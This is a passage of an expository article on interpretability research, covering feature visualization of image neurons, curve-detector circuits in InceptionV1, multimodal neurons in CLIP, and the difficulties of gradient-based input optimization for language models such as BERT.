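The theorems don't show that photographs are inherently better either. The photograph that activates a neuron most is also only one extreme and, like an optimized picture, doesn't determine how the neuron responds to other inputs. Evidence from across the neuron's range of activation helps, and it is easier to collect from a dataset.

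Geirhos and colleagues suggest still using optimized pictures to come up with hypotheses, but not to confirm them, and always combining them with other evidence, such as dataset examples.

### Combining and improving the pictures

*Feature Visualization* used optimized pictures together with photographs, so defenders of optimization can argue that it was never meant to replace photographs. Most of the experiments tested each kind of image separately, but the covered-square experiment also tested them together, and people did no better with both than with photographs alone. A researcher who spends an hour on one neuron might still gain more from the combination than a crowdworker who spends several seconds.

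Another reply is that the studies tested an old method. Fel and colleagues, whose method fixes the strength of each wave in the image, ran a version of the covered-square task with 174 participants and three networks. Their pictures helped people significantly more than the 2017 pictures, which were not significantly better than no pictures. The experiment didn't include photographs, so it doesn't show whether the new pictures help as much as photographs do. Fel and colleagues also warn that a realistic picture isn't necessarily a good explanation.

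*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) collects real images that strongly activate a neuron, then optimizes a picture to match the distribution of their activations in several layers, rather than to maximize the neuron's activation. A channel that fires in only a few places in the real images should then fire in only a few places in the picture, which discourages the repetition typical of older optimized pictures. For neurons inside the network, the method also gives more weight to the activations that matter to the chosen neuron, to keep out irrelevant content such as grass.

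The VITAL pictures are much easier to recognize than those made by earlier methods. CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text, named the correct class for 67% of the VITAL pictures made from one network, compared with 13% for the method of Fel and colleagues, 7% for the 2017 method, and 69% for real photographs. In a study, 58 people also rated the VITAL pictures higher and described them more accurately.

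But Görgün and colleagues didn't test whether their pictures explain a neuron better than the photographs used to make them. Their method also gives up some of the independence from photographs that made optimization attractive. If the photographs share an irrelevant background, only the weighting keeps that background out of the optimized picture.

Recent results on the reliability of optimized images are mixed. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) optimized images for a sparse-autoencoder feature in an image generator. At two of the three stages of generation where the feature was most active, the optimized images showed human figures, as did the dataset examples. At the third, optimization produced only plain images.

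*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the technique to a model that predicts brain responses. For a brain area known to respond to faces, repeated runs reliably produced something like a face, but the picture with the highest activation wasn't clearly the most face-like. The paper recommends choosing a representative picture by eye. That is reasonable when the area's function is known, but with an unfamiliar neuron it would let researchers pick the picture that fits their expectations.

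Real photographs can also be misleading. Zhou and colleagues point out that if researchers show the photographs that activate a feature above some cutoff, a slight change in the cutoff can replace many of the examples and make the feature appear to mean something else.

In their main experiments, Colin and colleagues gave participants an optimized picture for each feature, made with the method of Fel and colleagues, along with nine photographs and heat maps of where the feature fires. Participants then clicked on the place in a new photograph where the feature would fire, or described the feature in words, so they couldn't answer by elimination. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six networks. Participants located one network's features less accurately than any other's but were most confident about them, which is a good reason not to judge explanations by how clear they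 feel. Since everyone saw all three kinds of evidence, the study doesn't show how much the optimized picture contributed.

### Prediction and causation

As of 2026, no study has shown that optimized pictures help people predict a neuron's behavior better than photographs do. Photographs were clearly better in the two-photograph task, and the two were about equal in the covered-square task. At least for images, dataset examples are as good as or better than optimized pictures for predicting how a neuron will respond to ordinary inputs. None of these experiments used text.

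The causal argument for optimization still holds, because it concerns what raised the activation rather than what people can predict. Even if every detail in an optimized picture helps cause the activation, people can fail to understand the picture or fail to apply it to a photograph. The altered network is an extreme example, because the donut drawn by the optimizer does activate unit A but is irrelevant to how A responds to photographs.

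## How did pictures of neurons become a way to read a network's workings?

The experiments with human participants, the first of which appeared in 2020, treated an optimized picture as an explanation of a neuron. Before then, the researchers who made the 2017 pictures had begun using such pictures to label neurons, so that they could study how large numbers of neurons work together to classify an image.

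### Pictures as labels for activations

A researcher can record every activation in InceptionV1 as it processes a photograph, but a list of unit numbers and activations means little to a person. In 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* replaced each unit number with a picture optimized to activate that unit. For any position in the photograph, a reader can see the pictures for the most active units, sorted by activation. Over a dog's head, these might show a floppy ear, a snout and fur. Ian Johnson and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the article, named such a list a "semantic dictionary".

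"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" labels neurons with pictures rather than words because words lose detail. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how long and droopy the ears are and what surrounds them, but a verbal label would call them all "floppy ear". The paper uses optimization to make the pictures, to avoid spurious correlations, but notes that other methods would also work and that audio clips would be more natural labels in a network that processes sound. A semantic dictionary therefore needs examples of the kind of input the network processes, but they don't have to be optimized.

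The labels made attribution more informative. In the Labrador example, a reader can see that one of the channels that contributed heavily detects floppy ears. One interface compares two possible classes for the same photograph by showing which channels in layer mixed4d support each. Another traces a channel's activation back to the channels in an earlier layer that contributed to it.

There are still far too many activations to look at. The researchers therefore grouped neurons that fire together, using non-negative matrix factorization. They wrote a layer's activations as a table A, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximated it as

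A ≈ P × C

where P contains the strength of each group at each position, C contains the weight of each channel in each group, and no entry is negative. With six groups, the roughly 100,000 activations of mixed4a reduce to about 4,200 numbers. Each group is a combination of channels, so the optimizer can make a picture of it too. But the groups describe only one photograph, and the next one requires a new calculation.

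The article also raises two doubts about the method. A fixed label would mislead if a neuron meant different things in different images. Attribution might also be unreliable, because a simple estimate ignores interactions between neurons. The second problem is much smaller between neighboring layers, where the step is almost linear. The Circuits thread concentrated on these steps and on the weights, which are the same for every image.

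### Three speculative claims

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk about the thread, Olah (2020) compared a neural network to a program whose variables have no meaningful names. To reverse engineer the network, one must understand the neurons, then the weights that connect them. The optimized pictures serve as variable names, because a picture of a dog's head is easier to remember than "4b:409". By then the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage of the early layers.

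In *Zoom In*, the thread's opening essay, Olah and colleagues made three claims:

1. **Features.** Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
2. **Circuits.** Weights connect features to form circuits, which researchers can also rigorously study and understand.
3. **Universality.** Analogous features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks.

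Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and compared them to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept the first two, that cells are the basic units of living things and that each is both a distinct entity and a building block. The third, that cells form somewhat like crystals, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong version of an idea was useful to state even if it might turn out to be false. Distill also described the whole thread as early-stage exploratory research.

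Universality had the least support, and *Zoom In* calls the evidence for it "anecdotal". The team had found curve detectors in several image networks, including one trained to recognize places instead of objects. They had also repeatedly found high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. Earlier studies had found correlated neurons in different networks, but even highly correlated neurons can detect different things, such as fur and dogs. If universality were mostly false, researchers would have to study each important network separately. Research on language models later took up all three claims.

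### What it means to call a neuron a curve detector

The team tested its approach most thoroughly on ten neurons in layer mixed3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at a different orientation. Most researchers accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that neurons detect things like ears and faces. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges. They are also easy to draw artificially, and the layer is close enough to the input to trace every connection back to the pixels.

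Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, thought that people disagree about such neurons partly because "this neuron detects curves" can mean several things. They separated three claims about each neuron:

- **Causality:** the neuron responds to curves and not to something that merely accompanies them.
- **Generality:** it responds to a wide variety of curves, over a wide range of radii and largely regardless of color, brightness and texture.
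- **Purity:** it has no meaningful second function.

They also claimed that the neurons form a family that together covers all orientations.

*Zoom In* lists seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four concern how the neurons respond to images, and three concern the weights.

### Evidence from images

Pictures optimized to activate the neurons always show curves, even when the optimization includes a term that rewards variety among the pictures. This supports the claim that curves cause the neurons to fire. It is also strong evidence that no other stimulus activates them about as strongly, though a weaker second response could go unnoticed.

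The second argument uses dataset examples from the neuron's whole range. Cammarata and colleagues studied unit 379 of mixed3b, which has a positive activation in only 11% of cases. Nick Cammarata labeled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, including images for which the neuron's weighted sum was negative. Each image got one of four labels: a curve with about the right orientation, an imperfect curve, no curve, or a curve more than 45 degrees off. The labels separated cleanly by activation, with the strongest activations coming from good curves and the most negative values from curves at the wrong orientation.

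Many of the photographs that activate unit 379 most are of clocks, so it could be a clock detector. To check this, the researchers calculated which neurons in the previous layer had made it fire. This attribution is exact, since each earlier neuron adds its activation times its weight to unit 379's weighted sum. They then optimized pictures for the combination of neurons that had contributed, and these pictures showed the curves in the photographs.

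Strong activations are very rare, so to judge how much the weak ones matter, the researchers weighted each activation level by how often it occurs. An activation of 1,000 that occurs once in 10,000 cases then counts as much as an activation of 10 that occurs once in 100. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. *Curve Detectors* attributes the other 45% to labeling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Attribution revealed subtle curves in many images that Cammarata had labeled as something else. But this check is partly circular, because it relies on the network's own earlier curve and line detectors, which could also be misfiring.

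The labeled photographs show that the neuron rarely fires strongly without a curve. They are much weaker evidence that it fires whenever there *is* a curve, because curves are rare and a few labeling errors among the many weak activations would badly distort the result. The third argument, based on synthetic images, addresses this. The researchers drew curves with chosen orientations and radii, and some of these drawings activated the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The drawings contain no clocks or wheels, so they also strengthen the case for causality. Changing the colors or filling in the shapes made little difference, which supports generality.

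The researchers also drew angles to test whether the neuron responded to any shape with the right orientation. Angles activated it somewhat, mainly when one side lined up with part of its preferred curve, and the activation increased as the researchers rounded the corner. A straight edge at the right orientation also partially activated the neuron, which makes sense if we think of the edge as a curve with an infinite radius.

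The drawings also showed that the neurons' curve detection is not robust. Barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

For the fourth argument, joint tuning, the team took photographs that activate one of the neurons and rotated them. As that neuron's activation fell, the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose. This makes it unlikely that the ten neurons detect ten unrelated things whose optimized pictures all happen to look curved. The ten neurons leave two large gaps in the orientations they cover. Neurons that respond to curves in two orientations help fill these gaps, and Gorton (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find further curve detectors there, as combinations of neurons.

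### Reading the weights between two neurons

The other three arguments require reading the weights. Between two layers, the weights form a table with four dimensions: the horizontal and vertical offset, the earlier channel and the later channel. If a researcher picks one channel from each layer, what remains is a small grid, five by five for the curve detectors. The earlier channel's contribution to the later neuron at position (i, j) is

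Σ W[u, v] · a[i + u, j + v]

where a is the earlier channel's activation and u and v run from −2 to 2. A positive weight at (u, v) means that activity at that offset excites the later neuron, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it.

The grid alone shows where the earlier channel has an effect, but not what kind of pattern causes it. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) therefore put the optimized pictures of both neurons next to the grid. They compare the pictures to the names an engineer gives stored values when working out what a compiled program does.

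The grid of weights between a small curve detector in mixed3a and a mixed3b curve detector with the same orientation has large positive weights along a curve, with small or negative weights around it. So the later neuron fires when there are small curves with the right orientation at each point along a larger curve. If the two detectors have opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. The whole pattern rotates with the orientation of the mixed3b detector.

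The fifth argument is that the weights contain a recognizable method for detecting curves, built mostly from earlier curve and line detectors. The weights also support purity, the claim that the neuron responds only to curves, in a way that photographs cannot, because a rare second stimulus might be missing from the dataset, but the weights would still need a mechanism for responding to it. Olah and colleagues found no sign of such a mechanism, although they didn't know what many of the smaller weights do.

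The sixth argument is based on how the next layer uses the curve detectors. They feed into neurons for circles, spirals and curved three-dimensional surfaces, with weights arranged as one would expect. If the response to curves were an accidental by-product, there would be no reason for later neurons to use it this way.

For the seventh, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues report in *Curve Circuits* (2021) that they set the weights of curve detectors from scratch, based on their understanding of the originals. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. The artificial detectors responded to drawn curves roughly as the real ones did, over a range of radii and orientations, but did not reproduce the originals' tolerance of different colors and textures. Writing such a program required a specific account of how the neurons work. The match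 shows that the proposed method can produce the behavior on these drawings, though the original network may also do things that the replacement leaves out.

Together, the arguments are about as strong as the evidence for any neuron in an image network, but as *Zoom In* acknowledges, they don't rule out a rare stimulus that activates the neurons weakly. The team expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. Cammarata and colleagues say they had understood the basics at first glance from the optimized pictures and dataset examples. For most neurons in the network, a quick look like that had to be enough.

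### Larger circuits and misleading weights

The same approach works for more complicated features. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dogs' heads facing left and right. Over three layers, each pathway inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to a head facing either way. Some neurons in the pathways detect a head together with a neck, and the weights show that the head counts only if it is on the correct side. A simpler network could have responded to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

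An experiment can also show that a claim about a circuit is wrong, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. Olah reported that in one such test, removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that face right.

Reading weights has its own pitfalls. InceptionV1 often compresses a layer into a few channels before applying the next detectors, and those few channels are hard to interpret. The researchers skip them by multiplying the weights on either side, which ignores the step that turns negative values into zero. *Visualizing Weights* gives a case where this goes wrong. A boundary detector receives input from one detector for fine detail on the left and another for fine detail on the right. In simplified form, let h be the amount of fine detail on the left minus the amount on the right.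 The boundary detector then receives

max(0, h) + max(0, −h) = |h|

so it fires for a difference in either direction. Without the two maximum functions, the sum is h − h = 0, and the multiplied weights wrongly suggest that fine detail has no effect.

Another difficulty is that each neuron has many small weights, and researchers usually look only at the largest. The labels also fail for polysemantic neurons, because no single picture can show everything such a neuron responds to.

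### A neuron for Spider-Man

By 2021, the researchers were studying neurons with much more abstract meanings. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined CLIP, a model that learned to match images from the internet with their captions. CLIP has one part for images and another for text. In the image part, they found neurons that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words.

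Neuron 244 in the second-to-last layer of one CLIP model responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comics and drawings of the character, and to a picture of the word "spider". By comparison, a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects human faces responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text. In 2005, neuroscientists reported a neuron in a human brain similar to the Spider-Man neuron. It responded to photographs and sketches of the actor Halle Berry and to her written name. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh first noticed the Spider-Man neuron in dataset examples, not in an optimized picture.

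The team sampled 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of the image part and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic but with interpretable parts, and 6% not yet interpretable. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure is wide, from 64% to 88%.

Such neurons are difficult to visualize. When the optimizer tries to activate the Spider-Man neuron, it may draw a mask, a spider and letters on top of one another, or only one of them. Goh and colleagues therefore developed *faceted feature visualization*, which steers the optimizer toward a chosen theme. They collect images on the theme, such as faces or text, and train a simple linear classifier to tell them from ordinary images using the activations in an early layer. They then maximize

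f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the list of early-layer activations for the image x, f computes the neuron's activation from them, and w holds the classifier's weights. The first term is the ordinary objective. In the second, g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) is the attribution formula from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, applied to each early activation. The weights w give a higher score to contributions that are typical of the theme, so for the "face" theme, the objective increases more when facial features activate the neuron.

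OpenAI published pictures for six themes: text, faces, logos, architecture, indoor scenes and nature. Together, they show much more of a neuron's range than a single picture does. But the researcher chooses the themes, so the method cannot reveal a facet that nobody thought to look for, and a face in the "face" picture is not evidence that the neuron responds to faces more than to anything else. On the largest CLIP models, the team struggled to get feature visualization to work at all, and didn't know why.

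To see how a neuron's meaning changes at lower activations, the team applied the method from *Curve Detectors* to a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, labeling about 650 images from across its activation range. At activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. The neuron also fired, more weakly, for his close associates, such as Mike Pence.

Because these neurons can respond to both an object and its written name, the researchers predicted that writing on a photograph might change how CLIP as a whole classifies it. They found a neuron that responds to both waste containers and the word "trash". When they wrote "trash" eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a classifier built on CLIP labeled 95.4% of them as waste containers.

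Some of what CLIP represents doesn't correspond to a single neuron. CLIP often recognizes that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the team found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected the information was stored as a direction or in some more complicated form.

Goh and colleagues also searched for captions that match a neuron in the image part. They used hill climbing, which keeps a change to the text if it improves the text's score. The search produced "love a smile like this !rohmatyrevolt" for a happiness neuron and "omg! ftheshockedcofphie" for a shock neuron. The team chose these examples from a larger set because they fit the neurons' apparent meanings, but even these mix recognizable words with nonsense.

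## Why does gradient ascent work on pixels and fail on words?

The caption search for CLIP's neurons used trial and error instead of gradients. Between 2018 and 2023, three research groups tried using gradients on text, as others had on images, with mostly discouraging results.

### Small steps

If an optimizer makes one pixel slightly redder, the result is still an image, and if the step is small enough, the gradient predicts the change in activation well. *What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) points out that text doesn't allow such gradual changes, because there is nothing between the words "green" and "red" as there is between a green pixel and a red one.

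Image files are discrete too, since they usually store each color value as one of 256 levels. But the levels are so close together that an optimizer can treat the values as continuous and round them at the end, which barely changes the picture. By contrast, a token's number in the vocabulary is an arbitrary label, so token 5,001 isn't a slightly stronger version of token 5,000.

A gradient does exist for text. One can write a token as a list x with one entry for every token in the vocabulary: a one for the chosen token and zeros for all the others. Multiplying this list by the embedding table M picks out the token's embedding:

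e = xM

A neuron's activation has a gradient with respect to e or x, just as it has one with respect to pixels. But the gradient predicts the effect of slight changes, and the smallest change that produces real text is replacing one token with another, which may be too large for the prediction to hold.

Trying every possible input works only for very short texts. *Language Model Features*, an online write-up of experiments, ran all 50,257 tokens through the smallest GPT-2 model in about two seconds. At that rate, running all two-token sequences would take more than a day, and all three-token sequences about 160 years.

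### Optimizing the embedding

The simplest adaptation of the image method treats embeddings like pixels. The optimizer changes the vectors freely, and researchers then look up the token nearest to each result. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried this in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* and found that the average cosine similarity between an optimized vector and the nearest word was only 0.24. Nothing in the objective keeps the vectors near real words, and most of the embedding space is empty, as Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) observe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*.

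The token nearest to a point in embedding space can be a strange one. Rumbelow and Watkins clustered the token embeddings of GPT models and looked up the token nearest each cluster's center. They expected tokens typical of each cluster, but kept finding the same few odd strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". Many of these were among the tokens nearest the center of the whole vocabulary. Rumbelow and Watkins suspect that these tokens rarely appeared in the models' training data.

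Staying close to real tokens doesn't solve the problem either. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) studied continuous prompts, which are vectors placed before a language model's input and optimized until the model performs a task well. One task was to judge whether a movie review was positive. The researchers added a penalty that pulled the vectors toward the embeddings of an unrelated text, such as a line of computer code. Accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9% on average, although rounding the vectors to the nearest tokens reproduced the unrelated text almost perfectly. Across five tasks, prompts that rounded to a correct description of the task did no better than prompts that rounded to irrelevant text.

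This happens because each token is the nearest one for a whole region of the space, and a deep network can respond very differently to two vectors in the same region. The effect was stronger in larger models. Khashabi and colleagues optimized prompts for tasks rather than for neurons, but optimizing an embedding for a neuron requires the same rounding step. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) later avoided rounding by having the model itself describe the vectors, and the descriptions were often accurate.

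### Mixing tokens

Another approach restricts the optimizer to weighted mixtures of real tokens. In the formula e = xM, the list x can contain any numbers from zero to one that add up to one. With weights of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat", the model receives 70% of the embedding of "dog" plus 30% of the embedding of "cat". Gradient ascent works again because the weights can change gradually. However, the best mixture may contain many tokens, and the researcher wants one.

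Gumbel-softmax is a way of moving from a mixture to a single choice. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, developed it to train networks that choose at random among categories. If πᵢ is the probability of token i, its weight in the mixture is

yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

Each g is random noise, calculated as −log(−log u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With this noise, picking the token with the largest log πᵢ + gᵢ is the same as drawing a token at random with probabilities πᵢ. The pick is discrete and has no useful gradient, so the formula replaces it with a softmax, which has one.

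The temperature τ controls how evenly the softmax spreads weight across tokens. Without the noise, two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 get weights of 0.51 and 0.49 at a temperature of 10, 0.6 and 0.4 at 1, and 0.98 and 0.02 at 0.1. A low temperature gives something close to a real token, but the gradient varies greatly from one random draw to the next. Raising the temperature makes the gradient steadier, but the mixtures no longer resemble any token. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and gradually lower it to a small value above zero. On text, this lets the optimizer try mixtures before it converges on one token for each position.

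### How the best token gets lost

An invented example with three tokens shows how this can go wrong. Each embedding has two numbers, e₁ and e₂, and the neuron's activation is their product.

| Input | Embedding | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Token p | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Token q | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Token s | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.12 |
| Half p, half q | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 |

In any mixture of these tokens, the two numbers add up to at most 1, so their product can't exceed 0.25. The mixture of half p and half q reaches this maximum, but the product is 0 for p or q alone, and the real token with the highest product is s.

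If the optimizer starts with equal weights, the embedding is about (0.43, 0.47). At that point, the activation rises by 0.47 per unit of weight on p, 0.43 on q and 0.31 on s. The optimizer therefore shifts weight from s to p and q until it reaches the best mixture.

As the temperature falls, the mixture has to move toward either p or q alone. By the time it is 90% p and 10% q, the activation has dropped to 0.09, which is less than s alone would give, so adding s would now raise it. But the softmax scales the gradient for each token by its current weight, so a token whose weight is almost zero can hardly gain any. The optimizer ends with p or q alone, which gives an activation of zero.

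In this case, choosing the token *nearest* to the best mixture, instead of the one with the most weight, would give s. This simple fix works because the activation changes smoothly between the mixture and s. But in a real model, a token's neighbors may not activate the neuron at all.

### Some success with image captions

Gumbel-softmax did work in the first of the three experiments. Poerner and colleagues studied a small recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. One half predicts the next word, and the other predicts visual features of the scene the text describes. They trained the network on about 566,000 image captions and randomly chose 160 neurons from the two halves.

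For each neuron, they searched existing text for the sequence that activated it most and compared it with the results of several kinds of optimization. Optimizing the embeddings directly gave poor results after rounding to real words, and so did optimizing the weights of a mixture with an ordinary softmax or none. Optimizing with Gumbel-softmax generally reached higher activations than the search did.

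For one neuron in the visual half, the best five-word sequence from the search was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.44. The optimizer found "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", with 64.46. (The misspelling comes from the model's vocabulary.) Both texts show that the neuron responds to food, but the optimized one leaves out "a" and "and", as most optimized texts for the visual half did. Poerner and colleagues concluded that this half is largely insensitive to function words. This could have been missed using captions alone, because people write captions with function words whether or not the neuron responds to them.

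In the language half, a neuron that predicts "umbrella" had an optimized input ending in "under an", so the function words did matter for that neuron. In this case, as with pictures, optimization helped separate causes from correlates. It is less obvious what "fangs" contributes to the food neuron.

### BERT and the missing "hands"

Two years later, Bäuerle and Wexler tried Gumbel-softmax on BERT, a much more complex language model that Google published in 2018. They started each run from one of the ten sentences in a large collection of text that most activated the neuron. Since the optimizer could change words freely, it should have been able to match or exceed the neuron's activation on that sentence.

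Gradient ascent on words often failed. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence quickly turned into gibberish. For other neurons, the activation ended lower than it started. The optimizer succeeded more often when it could change only one word, but it still sometimes failed.

Bäuerle and Wexler were replacing only one word, so they could test every token in the vocabulary and see what the optimizer had missed. For one neuron and sentence, the best word was "hands". Like token s in the example above, "hands" had been given a very low weight early on, and the optimizer couldn't return to it. Near the end, the optimizer was choosing among the word pieces "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron strongly.

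They also found a neuron that responded strongly to the word "for" and looked at the tokens with embeddings most similar to that word's. None of the tokens they displayed was among the thirty most activating words for that position. If a neuron responds to one token but not to its neighbors, the gradient at a nearby point gives little indication that a high activation is close.

Later work on embeddings makes this explanation plausible. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested whether the tokens around a given token lie on a smooth surface, and found that for many tokens in each of four language models, they don't. However, the paper didn't study how neurons respond to tokens, and BERT wasn't one of the models.

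The optimizer did much better at a related task. Bäuerle and Wexler recorded a whole layer's activations on a sentence, then started from random words and optimized the input to reproduce those activations. This recovered much of the original sentence, especially from early layers. In later layers, some words came back as related ones, such as "venues" for "sites". The method itself was therefore sound, and a likely reason it did better here is that a whole layer provides hundreds of target numbers for every token, which few inputs can match, while a single neuron provides only one number.

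*Language Model Features* compared gradient methods with exhaustive search on the smallest GPT-2. The tokens that most activated the first four units of an early layer were "Pwr", "Claud", "Peb" and "View". The gradient methods found none of these, but they optimized a slightly different objective.

The same write-up reported much tidier results for Llama, a larger model, but these are probably an artifact. The optimized inputs for units 0, 1 and 2 consisted of entries 0, 1 and 2 of the vocabulary, and an untrained model produced the same inputs, so they can't reflect anything Llama had learned.

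Thompson and colleagues describe the BERT experiments as unsuccessful and the earlier ones on a smaller model as a moderate success. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, also mention partial success on smaller models. Mixtures of tokens can still help with easier problems. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) optimizes a mixture to find a one-token *label* for a feature instead of an input that activates it. The objective rewards labels that help a second model predict where the feature is active, and it penalizes spreading weight over many tokens. The method found suitable labels for features that detect animals, Chinese text and numbers, among others.

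### What does an activation of 42.5 mean?

Gumbel-softmax forces the optimizer to end with real words. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) objected that this rules out the best input if that input lies between words or far from all of them, so they optimized without any constraint and compared the resulting vectors with words only afterwards.

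Baeumel and colleagues sampled 924 neurons, 77 from each of BERT's 12 layers. These were units in each layer's output, not the ones inside the feed-forward stage that researchers usually call neurons. The input was a single free vector between the two markers that begin and end every BERT input. For comparison, they also fed the model every word in its vocabulary, one at a time.

The free vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each neuron averaged only 1.28. The average cosine similarity between a free vector and the nearest word was 0.124. By comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". The nearest word would have a similarity of about 0.15 even if the free vector and all 30,522 words pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions. Real embeddings aren't spread out randomly, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests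 that the free vectors have almost nothing to do with individual words.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words reach only about 3% of a neuron's potential, and that explaining a neuron by its most activating word is therefore unfaithful. They call the free vectors "maximally faithful interpretations". That description is right only if a neuron's response to such a vector is part of what the neuron encodes.

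BERT's embedding table contains 30,522 vectors, and the model never received any others as tokens during training. Training adjusted the weights to produce useful responses to those vectors in context, so how a neuron responds elsewhere in the embedding space is a by-product. A very high activation there shows that the neuron can reach that value, but it may never do anything similar on real text.

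Similarly, researchers working with images don't take the noisy pictures from unconstrained optimization as a neuron's true meaning. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes such pictures as far outside the range of natural images. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may be adversarial in this sense and recommend regularizers for future work.

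The 3% figure also comes from comparing the free vector with single words only. BERT normally reads whole passages, and a neuron that responds weakly to every isolated word could respond strongly to a phrase. The French neuron in Pythia-70M shows that a neuron can represent something real without being close to any one word. Baeumel and colleagues leave open whether single neurons encode some other unit of language.

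The free vectors could represent a meaning that no single word expresses. If so, a phrase or sentence with that meaning should activate the neuron much more than 1.28. The study didn't test this, so we can't tell whether the vectors represent wordless concepts or are adversarial inputs.

Their experiments on groups of neurons give some support to the method. For each of 100 words, they selected the neurons that the word activated most and optimized a vector for the whole group. When they used 250 neurons, chosen by how close the word brought each one to its highest activation on any word, the optimized vector was nearest to the original word in 67% of cases. For "hilltop", the next nearest words were "rooftop" and "horizon". With only 10 neurons, the optimized vector was almost never nearest to the original word.

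This is somewhat circular, as Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose the neurons by their response to the word. Still, the optimizer started from a random vector and could have ended anywhere. They suggest that in the other 33% of cases the group of neurons didn't encode the word. That is hard to accept without independent evidence, since the same explanation could be given for any failure of the method.

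The gap between free vectors and words was also much smaller for large groups of neurons. The free vector's activation was 33 times the word's for single neurons, but only 1.7 times for 450 neurons chosen in the same way. A strange vector that strongly activates one neuron is much easier to find than one that activates hundreds of neurons better than a real word does. The 42.5 may therefore mostly reflect how little a single neuron constrains the input.

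Baeumel and colleagues' results support a narrower conclusion, that looking up the nearest word is an unreliable way to read an optimized embedding. For 99.7% of the single neurons, the word nearest to the optimized vector was not the word that activated the neuron most. This conclusion agrees with Khashabi and colleagues' results on prompts.

### Image regularizers without a counterpart in text

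Most of the regularizers that made pictures readable rely on properties that text doesn't share.

Total variation penalties and blurring favor images whose neighboring pixels are similar, but neighboring words usually differ. The smoothest text is one word repeated, and words can't be averaged, as blurring requires. Optimizing Fourier coefficients instead of pixels has the same problem, since there is no obvious reason for low frequencies to dominate the coordinates of successive embeddings.

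Random transformations are also hard to adapt to text. Rotation and scaling have no equivalent for a sentence. Adding text before a passage roughly corresponds to shifting an image, but it also changes the passage's context. Words can be replaced with synonyms, but someone must first decide which words are interchangeable. Even a small edit, such as inserting "not", can reverse the meaning.

The change of color coordinates would be easier to transfer, because one can also measure and remove the correlations between the numbers in an embedding. That might speed up the search, but it wouldn't keep the optimizer near real tokens.

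Optimizing text also requires keeping the vectors close to real tokens, because most vectors aren't tokens, whereas any combination of pixel values is an image, even if it looks like noise. Rumbelow and Watkins used regularization and explicit constraints to do this, and found inputs that made a language model produce a chosen word. Baeumel and colleagues also report that regularizers brought their vectors closer to words in preliminary experiments. But a vector can be close to a token without behaving like it, as the continuous prompts that rounded to computer code show.

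*Language Model Features* looks for general assumptions about embeddings that could replace smoothness and tolerance of shifts, and finds no clear candidate. The learned prior is the image regularizer that transfers most naturally. A language model already estimates how probable a text is, so it can penalize gibberish as an image generator discourages noise. Graham and colleagues caution that an extremely probable text is often a repeated word. The penalty also needs real tokens to score, so Thompson and colleagues combined it with a search that replaces whole tokens.

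## Why did researchers move from neurons to sparse-autoencoder features?

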